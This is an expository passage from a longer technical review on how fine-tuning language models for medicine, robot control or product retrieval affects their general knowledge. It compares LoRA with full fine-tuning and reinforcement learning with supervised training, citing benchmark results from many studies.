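Baichuan used MMLU as part of a combined score when testing recipes on small models. For the finished model, it published results on three of MMLU's medical subjects, and its table of general ability covers only code and mathematics. The model roughly matched Qwen2.5 14B on those, but they reveal little about its knowledge of history or geography. The report on its successor, *Baichuan-M2* (2025), compares the model's general capability with that of Qwen3-32B, a strong general model, on mathematics, following instructions, writing and matching people's preferences. None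 of these is a broad test of knowledge.

Such omissions are common even within the specialty. Jeong and colleagues checked the reports on nine medical models or model families, including two that work with images. Three did not compare the medical model with the original, and none tested whether the differences could be due to chance. To measure the effect, the researchers repeated their own analysis less carefully, choosing the prompt to suit only the medical model and counting any difference in accuracy as a win or a loss. On medical knowledge without worked examples, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. The best prompt for Clinical Camel differed from the best one for Llama 2 mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

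People who propose new training methods have the opposite incentive, since their method looks better if the alternatives forget a lot. *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) covers upcycling, which turns one general model into several specialized parts with a router to select among them. All the existing upcycling methods it tested lowered average general scores on both model families, while the new method kept them highest. That may well be right, but inventors usually know how to get the best out of their own method and may spend less effort on its rivals.

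Testing a specialized model and the model it was fine-tuned from on the same questions, with suitable prompts, can show whether it kept or lost particular knowledge. The Panasonic models, for example, kept nearly all of their MMLU score. Such comparisons can't establish how often specialized models keep or lose knowledge, because developers can leave bad results out of their reports and choose not to release models that forgot too much. A missing MMLU score isn't evidence of forgetting either, since hospitals choosing a medical model may not need it to know subjects like geography. Where the weights are public, outsiders can run the missing tests, as Harmon and colleagues did for Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, and they have less reason to leave out bad results.

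## Models trained to control robots or retrieve items

The medical and industrial models still answered questions in words, so researchers could give them the same tests as the original models. Other models are fine-tuned to output something else, such as movements for a robot or, in some recommendation models, only product identifiers. Many of these models score close to zero on questions that the original model answered well, which makes them the hardest cases to reconcile with the view that general knowledge survives specialization.

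### How a vision-language model becomes a robot controller

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images, so it can caption a photograph or answer questions about it. Developers turn it into a robot controller by fine-tuning it on recordings of people steering a robot through tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. The result is called a vision-language-action model, or a robot model for short.

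A robot's movement is a list of numbers, such as joint angles, but a language model produces tokens. One solution is to divide the range of each number into bins and give each bin a token, often one the model rarely produces. Training can then use the ordinary next-token loss, with pieces of movement in place of words, but the resulting model is slow to generate movements. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, report that a token-based model called π0-FAST needs about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement.

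The other solution adds a smaller network, the action module, which takes the language model's activations as input and outputs continuous numbers. Developers often train it by flow matching, which teaches a network to turn random noise into a realistic movement. During training, the module receives a mixture of a recorded movement a and noise ω, τa + (1 − τ)ω, with τ between 0 and 1, and learns to predict the difference, ω − a. To control the robot, it starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a fraction of the difference it predicts. The module's weights are random at first, and the updates that correct its early errors also change the language model unless developers prevent it.

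Neither method rewards the model for answering a question in English.

### Merging a robot model with its original

Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, measured how much general ability two robot models had lost compared with PaliGemma, the 3-billion-parameter vision-language model they were built from. π0-FAST produces movements as tokens, and π0.5 uses flow matching. On VQAv2, a benchmark of questions about photographs, PaliGemma scored 53.8, π0-FAST 9.9 and π0.5 8.2, even though π0.5's training had included language tasks. PaliGemma never completed a simulated robot task.

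The researchers then tried to combine the two sets of abilities without retraining either model. The simplest method, weight interpolation, averages the two models' weights in a fixed proportion. The table compares this with two methods that learn the proportions. The robot column gives the lowest and highest success rates across three groups of simulated tasks.

| Model | Visual questions | Robot tasks (%) |
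|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 9.9 | 70–88 |
| Average, 30% π0-FAST | 32.4 | 0 |
| Average, 50% π0-FAST | 21.7 | 0 |
| Average, 90% π0-FAST | 9.0 | 5–17 |
| π0-FAST, learned for each direction | 28.9 | 61–80 |
| π0.5 | 8.2 | 88–96 |
| π0.5, learned for each layer | 38.2 | 3–6 |
| π0.5, learned for each direction | 48.7 | 88–93 |

Uniform averaging restored some language ability but destroyed robot control. Even when π0-FAST made up 90% of the average, the resulting model could barely move objects and answered questions no better than π0-FAST itself.

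The most successful method starts by subtracting PaliGemma's weights from the robot model's. In each layer this gives a matrix of changes, Δ. A standard technique called singular value decomposition splits Δ into a sum of simpler changes, σₖuₖvₖᵀ, each along its own direction and with its own size σₖ. The merged layer is

θ_merged = θ_PaliGemma + Σ αₖσₖuₖvₖᵀ

where each αₖ lies between 0 and 1. A value of 0 discards that part of the robot training, and a value of 1 keeps all of it. Aissi and colleagues froze both models and learned only the coefficients, about 380,000 of them, in three hours on one processor. They used 5,000 captions written by PaliGemma and 5,000 examples of the robot model's own movements. They also penalized the merged model when its outputs moved away from those of either source.

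With π0.5, the merged model scored 48.7 on visual questions and controlled the simulated robot almost as well as before. On a harder set of kitchen tasks, its success rates were 21–65%, compared with 25–71% for π0.5. The average coefficient was zero for the 200 largest directions and rose to about 0.8 among the smaller ones. Merging therefore removed the largest changes from robot training, but the model could still control the robot, apparently because control depended on many small changes. A single coefficient per layer can't treat large and small changes differently, which may be why the method that uses one recovered language but lost control.

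These results show that a model of this size can both control a robot well and answer questions. Because merging puts some of PaliGemma's own weights back, the results leave open whether π0.5 could still answer the questions before the merge.

### Lost knowledge or lost sentences

On some tests, a score near zero is too low to be explained by ignorance alone. The clearest example is in *TwinBrainVLA* (2026), which reports that a Qwen3-VL model's score on the POPE benchmark fell from 88.87% to 0.04% after training on robot data alone. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture, so guessing should score around 50%. The paper concludes that robot training overwrites the features needed to understand images. That may be true, but a score so far below guessing is poor evidence for it.

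OpenVLA, a robot model built from the vision-language model Prismatic, has similarly odd scores. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 0 on AI2D, a multiple-choice test about diagrams, where Prismatic had scored 54.6. On the English version of MMBench, another benchmark, the score fell from 66.2 to 0, but on the Chinese version it fell only from 55.7 to 43.0. Lost knowledge can't easily explain such a gap between two versions of the same test. A third robot model, MolmoAct, scored 57.5 on questions about text in photographs but 2.0 on AI2D, which is also far below the score expected from guessing. At least some of these zeros must result from the form of the answers.

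The captions that Aissi and colleagues collected from π0.5 also suggest that some recognition survived. The model wrote fragments such as "Kitchen pan", repeated a single word or produced garbled characters, but the readable words often matched the scene. *PriorVLA* (2026) describes a similar collapse later in training. A general robot model gave coherent answers about images, but its answers were unreadable after full fine-tuning on a particular robot task. *PriorVLA* supports this with a small set of examples rather than a benchmark.

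A fairer test would let the robot answer without writing. In *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?*, Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues (2026) turned 1,720 two-choice questions into short simulated tasks. In each task, two pictures lie on a table and the robot must put a cube on the correct one. The researchers ran every question twice, swapping the pictures the second time, so a robot that always moved left would score 50%. They tested the original vision-language models by asking in text whether a named picture was present and where it was.

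| Category | Prismatic, in text (%) | OpenVLA, by moving the cube (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Color | 96 | 89 |
| Shape | 85 | 64 |
| Celebrities | 99 | 50 |
| Telling the time | 96 | 49 |
| Living things | 82 | 52 |
| Emotions | 82 | 48 |
| Counting | 52 | 48 |

OpenVLA chose the right color 89% of the time, so it could evidently move the cube. But it was at chance on celebrities, clocks and emotions, so writing sentences is not its only problem. Its counting score isn't evidence of a loss, because Prismatic was already close to chance on counting. PaliGemma scored about 50% in every category of this test, so the low scores of π0, a robot model built from it, aren't evidence of forgetting either.

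The cube test doesn't establish that OpenVLA had forgotten the celebrities. Its training never required it to choose an object by recognizing a famous face, so it may have kept the knowledge without learning to use it to control the arm. To check this, Kachaev and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the correct side from each layer's activations. Averaged over four categories, including emotions and counting, probe accuracy was 68.7% at the best layer of OpenVLA's language model, while the robot itself chose correctly about 50% of the time. Probe accuracy tended to peak in the middle layers and fall towards the output. The model therefore encoded some information about the correct side that didn't reach the arm. Choosing the best layer somewhat inflates the 68.7% figure, and measuring how much knowledge was lost would require the same figure for Prismatic.

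Fine-tuning may also damage vision itself. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) examines attention maps, which show the parts of an image that a model uses when it processes a word. After ordinary fine-tuning, OpenVLA's maps were diffuse and noisy instead of centering on the object named in the instruction. However, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that robot models that seem to have forgotten an earlier task can often recover it with very little retraining. That result concerns robot skills, so it may not hold for knowledge of celebrities or clocks.

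The most plausible explanation is that robot training harms a model in several ways. The model loses its tendency to answer in sentences, which accounts for the scores below chance. It also becomes less able to act on what it recognizes, and it probably loses some of its ability to recognize things. All of these tests are about things in pictures, so they provide almost no evidence of what a robot model knows about AI or its developers.

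### Protecting the language model during training

An untrained action module can disrupt the language model behind it. Driess and colleagues tried to prevent this by freezing the language model and training only the module, but performance was 0%. The original model had not been trained on robot data, so its activations lacked the information the module needed.

An alternative called knowledge insulation lets information pass from the language model to the action module but stops gradients, the signals used to update the weights, from passing back. The language model instead learns about movement by predicting action tokens, and it continues to train on general images and text. The action tokens are needed only in training. When the robot runs, the faster action module produces the movements.

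The insulated model followed instructions better than π0, which doesn't stop the gradients. In one demonstration, π0 picked up a piece of trash when it was supposed to put a spoon in a bin. π0 also needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach similar performance at clearing a table. Models that also trained on general images and text often followed instructions well even when the gradients weren't stopped. That general data was especially important when the robot had to handle unfamiliar objects.

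Driess and colleagues tested whether robots did what people asked. This is only indirect evidence of general knowledge, because a model can follow instructions well and still answer visual questions poorly. In tests by Aissi and colleagues, π0.5 succeeded at 90% of the tasks in which the goal changed but the scene stayed the same, yet it scored 8.2 on visual questions. Its developers used an earlier form of this recipe, training on action tokens first and adding the action module later.

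Hancock and colleagues changed the data instead. They had Google's Gemini rewrite recorded demonstrations as ordinary text that gave a subtask (such as moving to an object), a rough plan (such as "move down and slightly forward"), and the distances in digits. They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on this text with low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave the original weights frozen. For comparison, they trained a second version on the same data but replaced the ten digits with ten tokens that Gemma almost never uses.

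| Model | Diagrams (AI2D) | Text in photographs (TextVQA) | Charts (ChartQA) | Mixed image questions (MMStar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5 | 68.9 | 55.1 | 46.3 |
| Trained with rare tokens | 74.1 | 64.2 | 41.8 | 45.2 |
| Trained with ordinary digits | 74.0 | 64.9 | 58.3 | 48.0 |

Both versions kept most of Gemma's abilities, and the choice of tokens made little difference except on charts. Hancock and colleagues therefore attribute most of this retention to LoRA. The small amount of robot data probably doesn't explain it, because another robot model, ECoT, learned from the same collection of demonstrations and scored 0 on diagrams, although ECoT was built from Prismatic rather than Gemma.

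Ordinary digits had a clearer benefit when the robot had to apply its knowledge. In one task, it had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who did not appear in the robot data. The version with ordinary digits succeeded in 60% of 30 trials and the version with rare tokens in 30%. Both had kept much the same knowledge, judging by question-answering tests, but the version with ordinary digits was better at acting on it. The method is slow, taking a median of 6.1 seconds to generate each set of movements, and the robot can't rotate its gripper. OpenVLA, which had far more robot data, did better on the simplest tasks.

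Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ChatVLA-2*, also tried to connect the knowledge a model keeps to a robot's actions. Their model contains eight sub-networks and uses two at a time, so that language and control don't have to share the same weights. The researchers first trained it on images and text together with robot data, then froze the language model and trained only the action module. The robot had to read a handwritten sum on a whiteboard and pick up the card with the answer.

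The model succeeded in 43 of 52 trials with sums that weren't in the robot data, compared with 8 for π0. Its ability to do arithmetic probably came from pretraining, because the researchers had removed examples containing numbers or mathematical symbols from one of the main image-and-text datasets. Without the final stage of training, the model still scored 1.33 out of 2 for mathematical reasoning but completed only 12 trials, often working out the answer but failing to pick up the right card.

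Even so, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they are "unable to fully retain the pre-trained knowledge" and that many abilities inevitably disappear during robot training. Mixing in general data doesn't reliably prevent this loss. ChatVLA-2 used this approach and had good results, but π0.5 also used it and did badly on visual questions, and *TwinBrainVLA* reports that an equal mixture of robot data and image questions failed to prevent the loss.

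He and Xu (2026) reviewed 232 works on robot learning in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* and concluded that there is only "thin evidence" on whether knowledge from the web survives action training. They consider the experiments by Driess and colleagues the clearest controlled result, but note that how much it takes to restore the lost knowledge is still unsettled. Their caution is reasonable, since most comparisons are between robot models that differ in original model, data and training method all at once.

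### A language model that outputs only products

Similar losses can occur without robots or images. In generative retrieval, a model receives a list of items a person has chosen and predicts the next one. *ORBIT* (Verma, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to do this with Amazon product reviews. Each product had an identifier made of four new tokens, so the model learned to output identifiers, and nothing in the training required it to keep writing English.

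Training on sports products lowered the model's average score on eight text benchmarks from 35.7 to 15.5. Nearly all of the loss came within the first 2,000 of 50,000 training steps, judging by a run on toys and games. Scores dropped to 0 on three benchmarks that require a written answer, including the trivia test TriviaQA. Two others, ARC-Challenge and BoolQ, compare the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, so it doesn't have to write anything. Its scores on these fell to what it would get by always choosing the most common answer. Difficulty writing answers therefore can't explain the whole decline, although brief retraining might still have restored some of the knowledge.

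Averaging the final weights with the originals didn't produce a model that was good at both text and retrieval. But Verma and colleagues noticed that text scores were lower when the weights had moved further from their starting point, measured as the share of weights that had changed sign. Their method, ORBIT, checks this share after every update. If it exceeds a limit, such as 0.7%, ORBIT averages each weight with its original value and continues training.

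| Model | Text average | Correct product in top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 35.7 | 0 |
| Ordinary retrieval training | 15.5 | 3.8 |
| ORBIT, 0.7% limit | 28.9 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.0 | 0 |
| Ordinary retrieval training | 15.6 | 3.6 |
| Averaging every 2,000 steps | 48.1 | 2.5 |
| ORBIT, 0.7% limit | 47.9 | 2.6 |

If a model with no useful text ability scores about 15.5, the smaller ORBIT model kept roughly two thirds of its text ability and the larger one kept nearly four fifths. Both lost about a third of their retrieval performance. For the larger model, averaging on a fixed schedule worked almost as well, so frequently returning to the original weights seems to matter more than measuring the distance from them.

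The ORBIT runs used a learning rate of 0.001, while ordinary training peaked at 0.02, so the smaller updates alone might have protected the text abilities. But when the researchers kept the lower rate and set a very loose limit on how far the weights could move, using a different measure of distance, the text average was 15.8. The lower rate was not enough without a tight limit.

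## Low-rank adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Hancock and colleagues attributed most of what their robot model kept after fine-tuning to low-rank adapters. According to *Made in Hungary* (2026), the team behind Racka, a Hungarian adaptation of Qwen3-4B, chose low-rank adaptation (LoRA) because it should "inherently aid in overcoming catastrophic forgetting". LoRA often reduces forgetting, but its design doesn't guarantee this.

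### How an adapter changes a layer

Full fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA freezes W, learns two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product:

W′ = W + γAB

If W has d rows and k columns, A is d × r and B is r × k. The developer chooses the rank r, which is usually small, and a scaling factor γ. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix at rank 16, A and B together contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers. W contains about 16.8 million, so LoRA trains about 0.8% as many numbers as full fine-tuning. B normally starts at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original.

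A low-rank adapter can change a model's answers on subjects unrelated to its fine-tuning, even though the original weights W are frozen. For input activations x, the adapted layer outputs Wx + γABx, where AB is the adapter's update and γ scales it. At rank 16, the adapter responds to only 16 directions in x, but a question about Oasis will almost always have some component along them, just as an insurance claim does. The rank also doesn't limit how large AB can become. Because W is frozen, a developer can remove the adapter and recover the original model with all its knowledge, but that is little help to someone questioning the claims model while the adapter is in place.

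### What Llama 2 learned and forgot

Most later work starts from *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared low-rank adapters with full fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 7B on code or mathematics, using either continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens or instruction tuning on problems with answers. They tuned the learning rate separately for adapters and full fine-tuning. They measured learning on Python and grade-school mathematics problems, and forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice benchmarks covering everyday events, ambiguous pronouns and grade-school science.

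The table gives the scores as percentages. The general and new-skill scores in a row don't always come from the same point in training.

| Training | LoRA rank | General, full | General, LoRA | New skill, full | New skill, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 256 | 54.5 | 61.7 | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Code, instruction tuning | 64 | 41.4 | 50.9 | 49.7 | 41.7 |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 256 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 29.3 | 20.3 |
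| Maths, instruction tuning | 256 | 55.9 | 56.7 | 64.2 | 63.4 |

Random guessing would score about 33% on the general benchmarks. After instruction tuning on code, the fully fine-tuned model scored only 8 points above that, while the LoRA model scored almost 18 points above it. Answer format can't explain the difference, because scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. After tuning on mathematics, the two methods differed by less than a point. The benchmarks mostly test common sense and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about knowledge of history or geography.

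LoRA retained more than full fine-tuning but learned the new material less well. In continued pretraining on code, the rank-256 adapter needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the skill that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. On mathematics, it never reached full fine-tuning's level. Lower ranks did even worse on code instructions, where a rank-16 adapter solved 35.8% of the Python problems after four passes through the data. One likely reason is that full fine-tuning on code produces weight changes with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical adapter.

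### Does LoRA forget less only because it learns less?

One result from Biderman and colleagues is evidence that LoRA doesn't forget less than full fine-tuning merely because it learns less. With code instructions, a rank-256 adapter solved 49.8% of the Python problems, as many as full fine-tuning, and still forgot less. But with mathematics instructions, full fine-tuning gave a slightly better combination of learning and retention.

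Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, tested the objection more directly by comparing models that had reached equivalent accuracy with each method. They trained RoBERTa-base (about 125 million parameters) on six text-classification tasks, then measured how well each model could still predict words in a sample of its pretraining text. For all six tasks, full fine-tuning reduced this ability more than LoRA did. Llama 2 7B models showed the same pattern, but they came from Biderman and colleagues, so they don't provide independent confirmation.

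Results for other small models are mixed. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) taught models an invented vocabulary and found that LoRA caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, although it still made the models worse at predicting Wikipedia text. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found almost no difference between the two methods on Qwen2.5 1.5B. On MMLU, the model learned 168 new answers with either method, and lost 188 old ones with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On medical questions, it lost 264 with full fine-tuning and 286 with LoRA.

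The learning rate may matter more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained models at many learning rates and saved checkpoints during training. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that full fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. This held for GPT-2 small (about 124 million parameters) and for Llama 2 7B trained on mathematics. When they considered only the learning rate that gave the best results on the new task, they reproduced the finding that LoRA learns less and forgets less.

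The two studies are therefore compatible. Biderman and colleagues compare the methods when each is tuned for the new skill. Liu and colleagues show that a developer who also cares about old abilities can get a better compromise than LoRA offers by lowering the learning rate of full fine-tuning. But their only test at 7 billion parameters used mathematics, where full fine-tuning already looked competitive. They tested code, where LoRA had its clearest advantage, only on GPT-2 small.

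Careless comparisons can also make LoRA seem to preserve more knowledge than it does. LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, and people often forget to raise it when they switch. An adapter trained at too low a rate will seem to protect knowledge when it has just learned very little. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that researchers should tune every method for both learning and retention before comparing them.

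### Intruder dimensions

The singular value decomposition that Aissi and colleagues used to merge robot models can also show how an adapter does damage. Shuttleworth and colleagues used it to find the ten strongest directions of each fine-tuned matrix, then compared them with every direction in the original. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a direction yⱼ an intruder dimension if it resembled none of the original directions xᵢ:

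maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ) < ε

where ε is a threshold. LoRA models contained many intruder dimensions, while fully fine-tuned models had almost none.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, the researchers shrank the strongest one in each matrix. In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics at rank 256, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their size reduced forgetting by a third and lowered test accuracy by only 0.1%. Shrinking original directions of similar strength made forgetting worse. Much of the damage evidently came from a few directions that could be weakened with little effect on the new task.

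When Shuttleworth and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA adapters for RoBERTa-base to judge how two sentences relate, higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions and more forgetting, with no corresponding gain in accuracy. At the highest rates, LoRA caused more forgetting than full fine-tuning.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, report a similar effect in GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With a learning rate of 0.001, LoRA training on medical abstracts lowered perplexity on medical text by 7.4% and raised it on Wikipedia text by 1.1%. With a rate of 0.01, medical perplexity fell only slightly more, by 7.7%, but Wikipedia perplexity rose by 10.4%.

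Intruder dimensions can explain why some adapters forget more than others, but not why full fine-tuning often forgets more than LoRA, because full fine-tuning produces almost none of them. Its forgetting presumably comes from many small changes to existing directions.

The same recipe can also be much more dangerous for one model than for another. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *The Intruder Threshold*, estimate how far an adapter can be scaled up before an intruder appears:

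s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(AB))

Here θ̄ is a threshold calculated from the original matrix, and σ₁(AB) is the size of the adapter's strongest component. If s* is below 1, the formula predicts an intruder at the adapter's normal strength. In rank-256 adapters, intruders appeared in 0% of matrices in OLMo-2-7B, 8–17% in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 91% in Mistral-7B. Doubling the strength of the Mistral adapter raised its perplexity on general text from 9.7 to 9,092. Limiting the adapter's strength in each layer cut forgetting by 62% in the most fragile model without hurting performance on the new task.

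Intruder dimensions can also build up when a developer trains a model on one task after another. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on six tasks in a row, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next, and LoRA lost earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning did. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite with BERT-base, a model of similar size. Average forgetting was 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. But LoRA also ended with lower average accuracy, 59.5% against 64.5%, so it may have forgotten less partly because it learned less. An insurer with several tasks can avoid the buildup by training a separate adapter for each task and never merging the adapters.

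### Adapters designed to forget less

LaLoRA, a method from Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, discourages changes to the adapter weights that matter most for general ability. In its simplest form, it adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

loss = task loss + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

Each wᵢ is an adapter weight and wᵢ⁰ is its starting value. Fᵢ estimates how sharply a change in that weight would raise the loss on general data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

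Sliwa and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on grade-school mathematics and measured forgetting with the three benchmarks that Biderman and colleagues used.

| Method | General score (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, tuned for retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, tuned for learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Equal penalty on all weights, tuned for retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
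| Equal penalty on all weights, tuned for learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |

LaLoRA recovered 4 points of general accuracy and lost less than a point of mathematics accuracy. It clearly outperforms an equal penalty on all weights only when both are tuned for retention. The researchers estimated each weight's importance using examples from the same three benchmarks that measured general accuracy, which could have protected those tests in particular. But examples from one benchmark also reduced forgetting on the other two, so the protection extends beyond the data used to calculate it.

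Yao and colleagues use GAIN, which multiplies existing weights instead of adding to them. In its basic form, W′ = SW, where the diagonal matrix S scales each row of W separately. They trained five models, from 774 million to 70 billion parameters, on eight kinds of text in sequence. After training with an extended version of GAIN, perplexity on the earlier kinds of text was 7–13% lower than in the original models, while after LoRA it was 18–36% higher. In a related test with seven kinds of text, Llama 2 70B's score on yes-or-no questions about short passages fell 14.6 points with LoRA and 2.5 points with GAIN.

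These results make LoRA look worse than it probably is. The main comparison used one learning rate for every model, which was evidently too high for some of them. When Yao and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on fiction with LoRA at that rate, its perplexity on fiction rose by 17.5%, so the model got worse at what it was supposed to learn. A lower rate almost eliminated the damage to GPT-2 Large after training on one kind of text, but perplexity on earlier text still rose by 10.2% over all eight kinds. The Llama result does show that a badly tuned adapter can damage even a 70-billion-parameter model.

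GAIN may succeed simply because it changes the weights very little. In GPT-2 Large, 98.7% of the basic version's scaling factors stayed within 5% of 1. Yao and colleagues instead attribute its success to a theorem that scaling can't introduce output directions the original matrix lacked. But a square matrix of full rank already covers every direction, so the theorem excludes none for such a matrix.

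### Tests on newer models

Newer models can still forget a lot when fine-tuned with LoRA. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B lost an average of 7.4 points on four general benchmarks, including MMLU, after LoRA fine-tuning.

Under milder conditions, the choice of method may hardly matter. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated Llama 3.2 3B with newer information, and neither full training nor LoRA noticeably damaged its older knowledge. On questions about the period before the model's original cutoff date, the original, the fully trained version and two LoRA versions all scored between 0.530 and 0.537 out of 1. LoRA learned slightly less about later events, scoring 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256, compared with 0.540 for full training and 0.484 for the original model.

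The most careful recent comparison of adapters is Li, Lu and Liu's *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026). They tested ordinary LoRA and five alternatives on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, chose a learning rate for each method separately and repeated each run three times. Only seven of the 64 papers on adapter methods that they reviewed clearly documented using separate validation data to choose each method's learning rate from at least three candidates.

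Ordinary LoRA caused the least forgetting in most of the tests. Training with it on 20,000 coding examples raised loss on Wikipedia text by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0107 for Llama, or about 0.2% and 1.1% in perplexity. PiSSA, an adapter that starts from the strongest directions of the original weights, raised Llama's perplexity by about 4.4%. PiSSA scored higher than LoRA on one coding test and slightly lower on another.

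LoRA wasn't always the safest choice. With the smallest adapters for mathematics, Qwen got its best development score at a high learning rate, and it forgot more with LoRA than with any of the alternatives. Li and colleagues didn't include full fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether it would have caused more forgetting. A 1% rise in perplexity makes widespread loss of Wikipedia knowledge unlikely, but Llama could still have lost individual facts, such as where Oasis first played.

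## How the training signal, learning rate and model capacity affect forgetting

Low-rank adapters limit how fine-tuning can change the weights. Forgetting also depends on where the training examples come from, how large the updates are and how much capacity the model has left for new information. An insurer could train its claims model on replies written by its staff, or let the model write its own replies and reward the correct ones. The two resulting models might handle claims equally accurately but keep different amounts of general ability.

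### KL divergence

Researchers often use KL divergence to measure how far a fine-tuned model's outputs have moved from the original's. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

It is zero when P and Q are identical, and large when Q gives very little probability to something that is likely under P.

Suppose the original model approves a borderline claim with probability 50% and otherwise rejects it. If fine-tuning raises the approval probability to 60%, the divergence of the new model from the original is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02. If fine-tuning raises it to 99%, the divergence is about 1.61. The order of the models matters, since swapping them in the second case gives about 0.64. For a language model, the outcomes are possible tokens or whole replies, and researchers average the divergence over many prompts.

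### Why reinforcement learning may stay closer to the original

Most tasks can be done well in many ways. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original model. Because the model learns from its own attempts, training mostly strengthens replies that it already gives sometimes. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards the replies in the dataset, however unlikely the model was to write them.

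Suppose the original model replies "Approve" 40% of the time, "Claim approved" 40% of the time and "Reject" 20% of the time, and either form of approval is correct. If training removes the wrong reply and keeps the other two equally likely, each rises to 50%. The divergence, this time with the new model as P, is ln(0.5/0.4), or 0.22. If the insurer's staff always write "Claim approved", supervised training pushes that reply towards 100% and the divergence towards ln(1/0.4), or 0.92. Both models are always right, but the second diverges about four times as much because it was also trained to use the staff's wording.

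The 50–50 split is the closest distribution to the original that never gives a wrong reply. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that keeping only a model's correct outputs always produces the closest such distribution. They then treat reinforcement learning as two repeated steps, keeping the correct outputs and fitting the model to them, and show that it converges to the closest always-correct model. The proof assumes right-or-wrong rewards and a mathematically convenient family of distributions, which neural networks generally don't form, so it explains why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original model but doesn't guarantee that it will.

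Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and trained the robot model OpenVLA to pick up a can in simulation. Reinforcement learning used only a success-or-failure reward, with no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. The supervised mathematics and chemistry runs used answers written by DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between new skill and earlier abilities. With reinforcement learning, scores on earlier abilities, including MMLU for the language models, hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only with substantial forgetting, and in mathematics even small gains came with large losses in earlier abilities. Supervised runs on chemistry showed the same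 trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers used an image network small enough to train hundreds of times. After it had learned to recognize digits and clothing, they fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even label for an even digit. A curve based on KL divergence, measured only on the new digit task, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34–58%. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

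The researchers also tested whether the divergence or the training method caused the forgetting. For the digit task, they could calculate the perfectly accurate labels closest to the original network's outputs, and supervised training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. On chemistry, training the model only on its own correct answers worked much like full reinforcement learning. A method that trained the model on outside answers and pushed it away from wrong ones behaved like ordinary supervised training. The insurer might therefore get much of the benefit of reinforcement learning by having the model draft replies and fine-tuning it on the drafts that staff accept.

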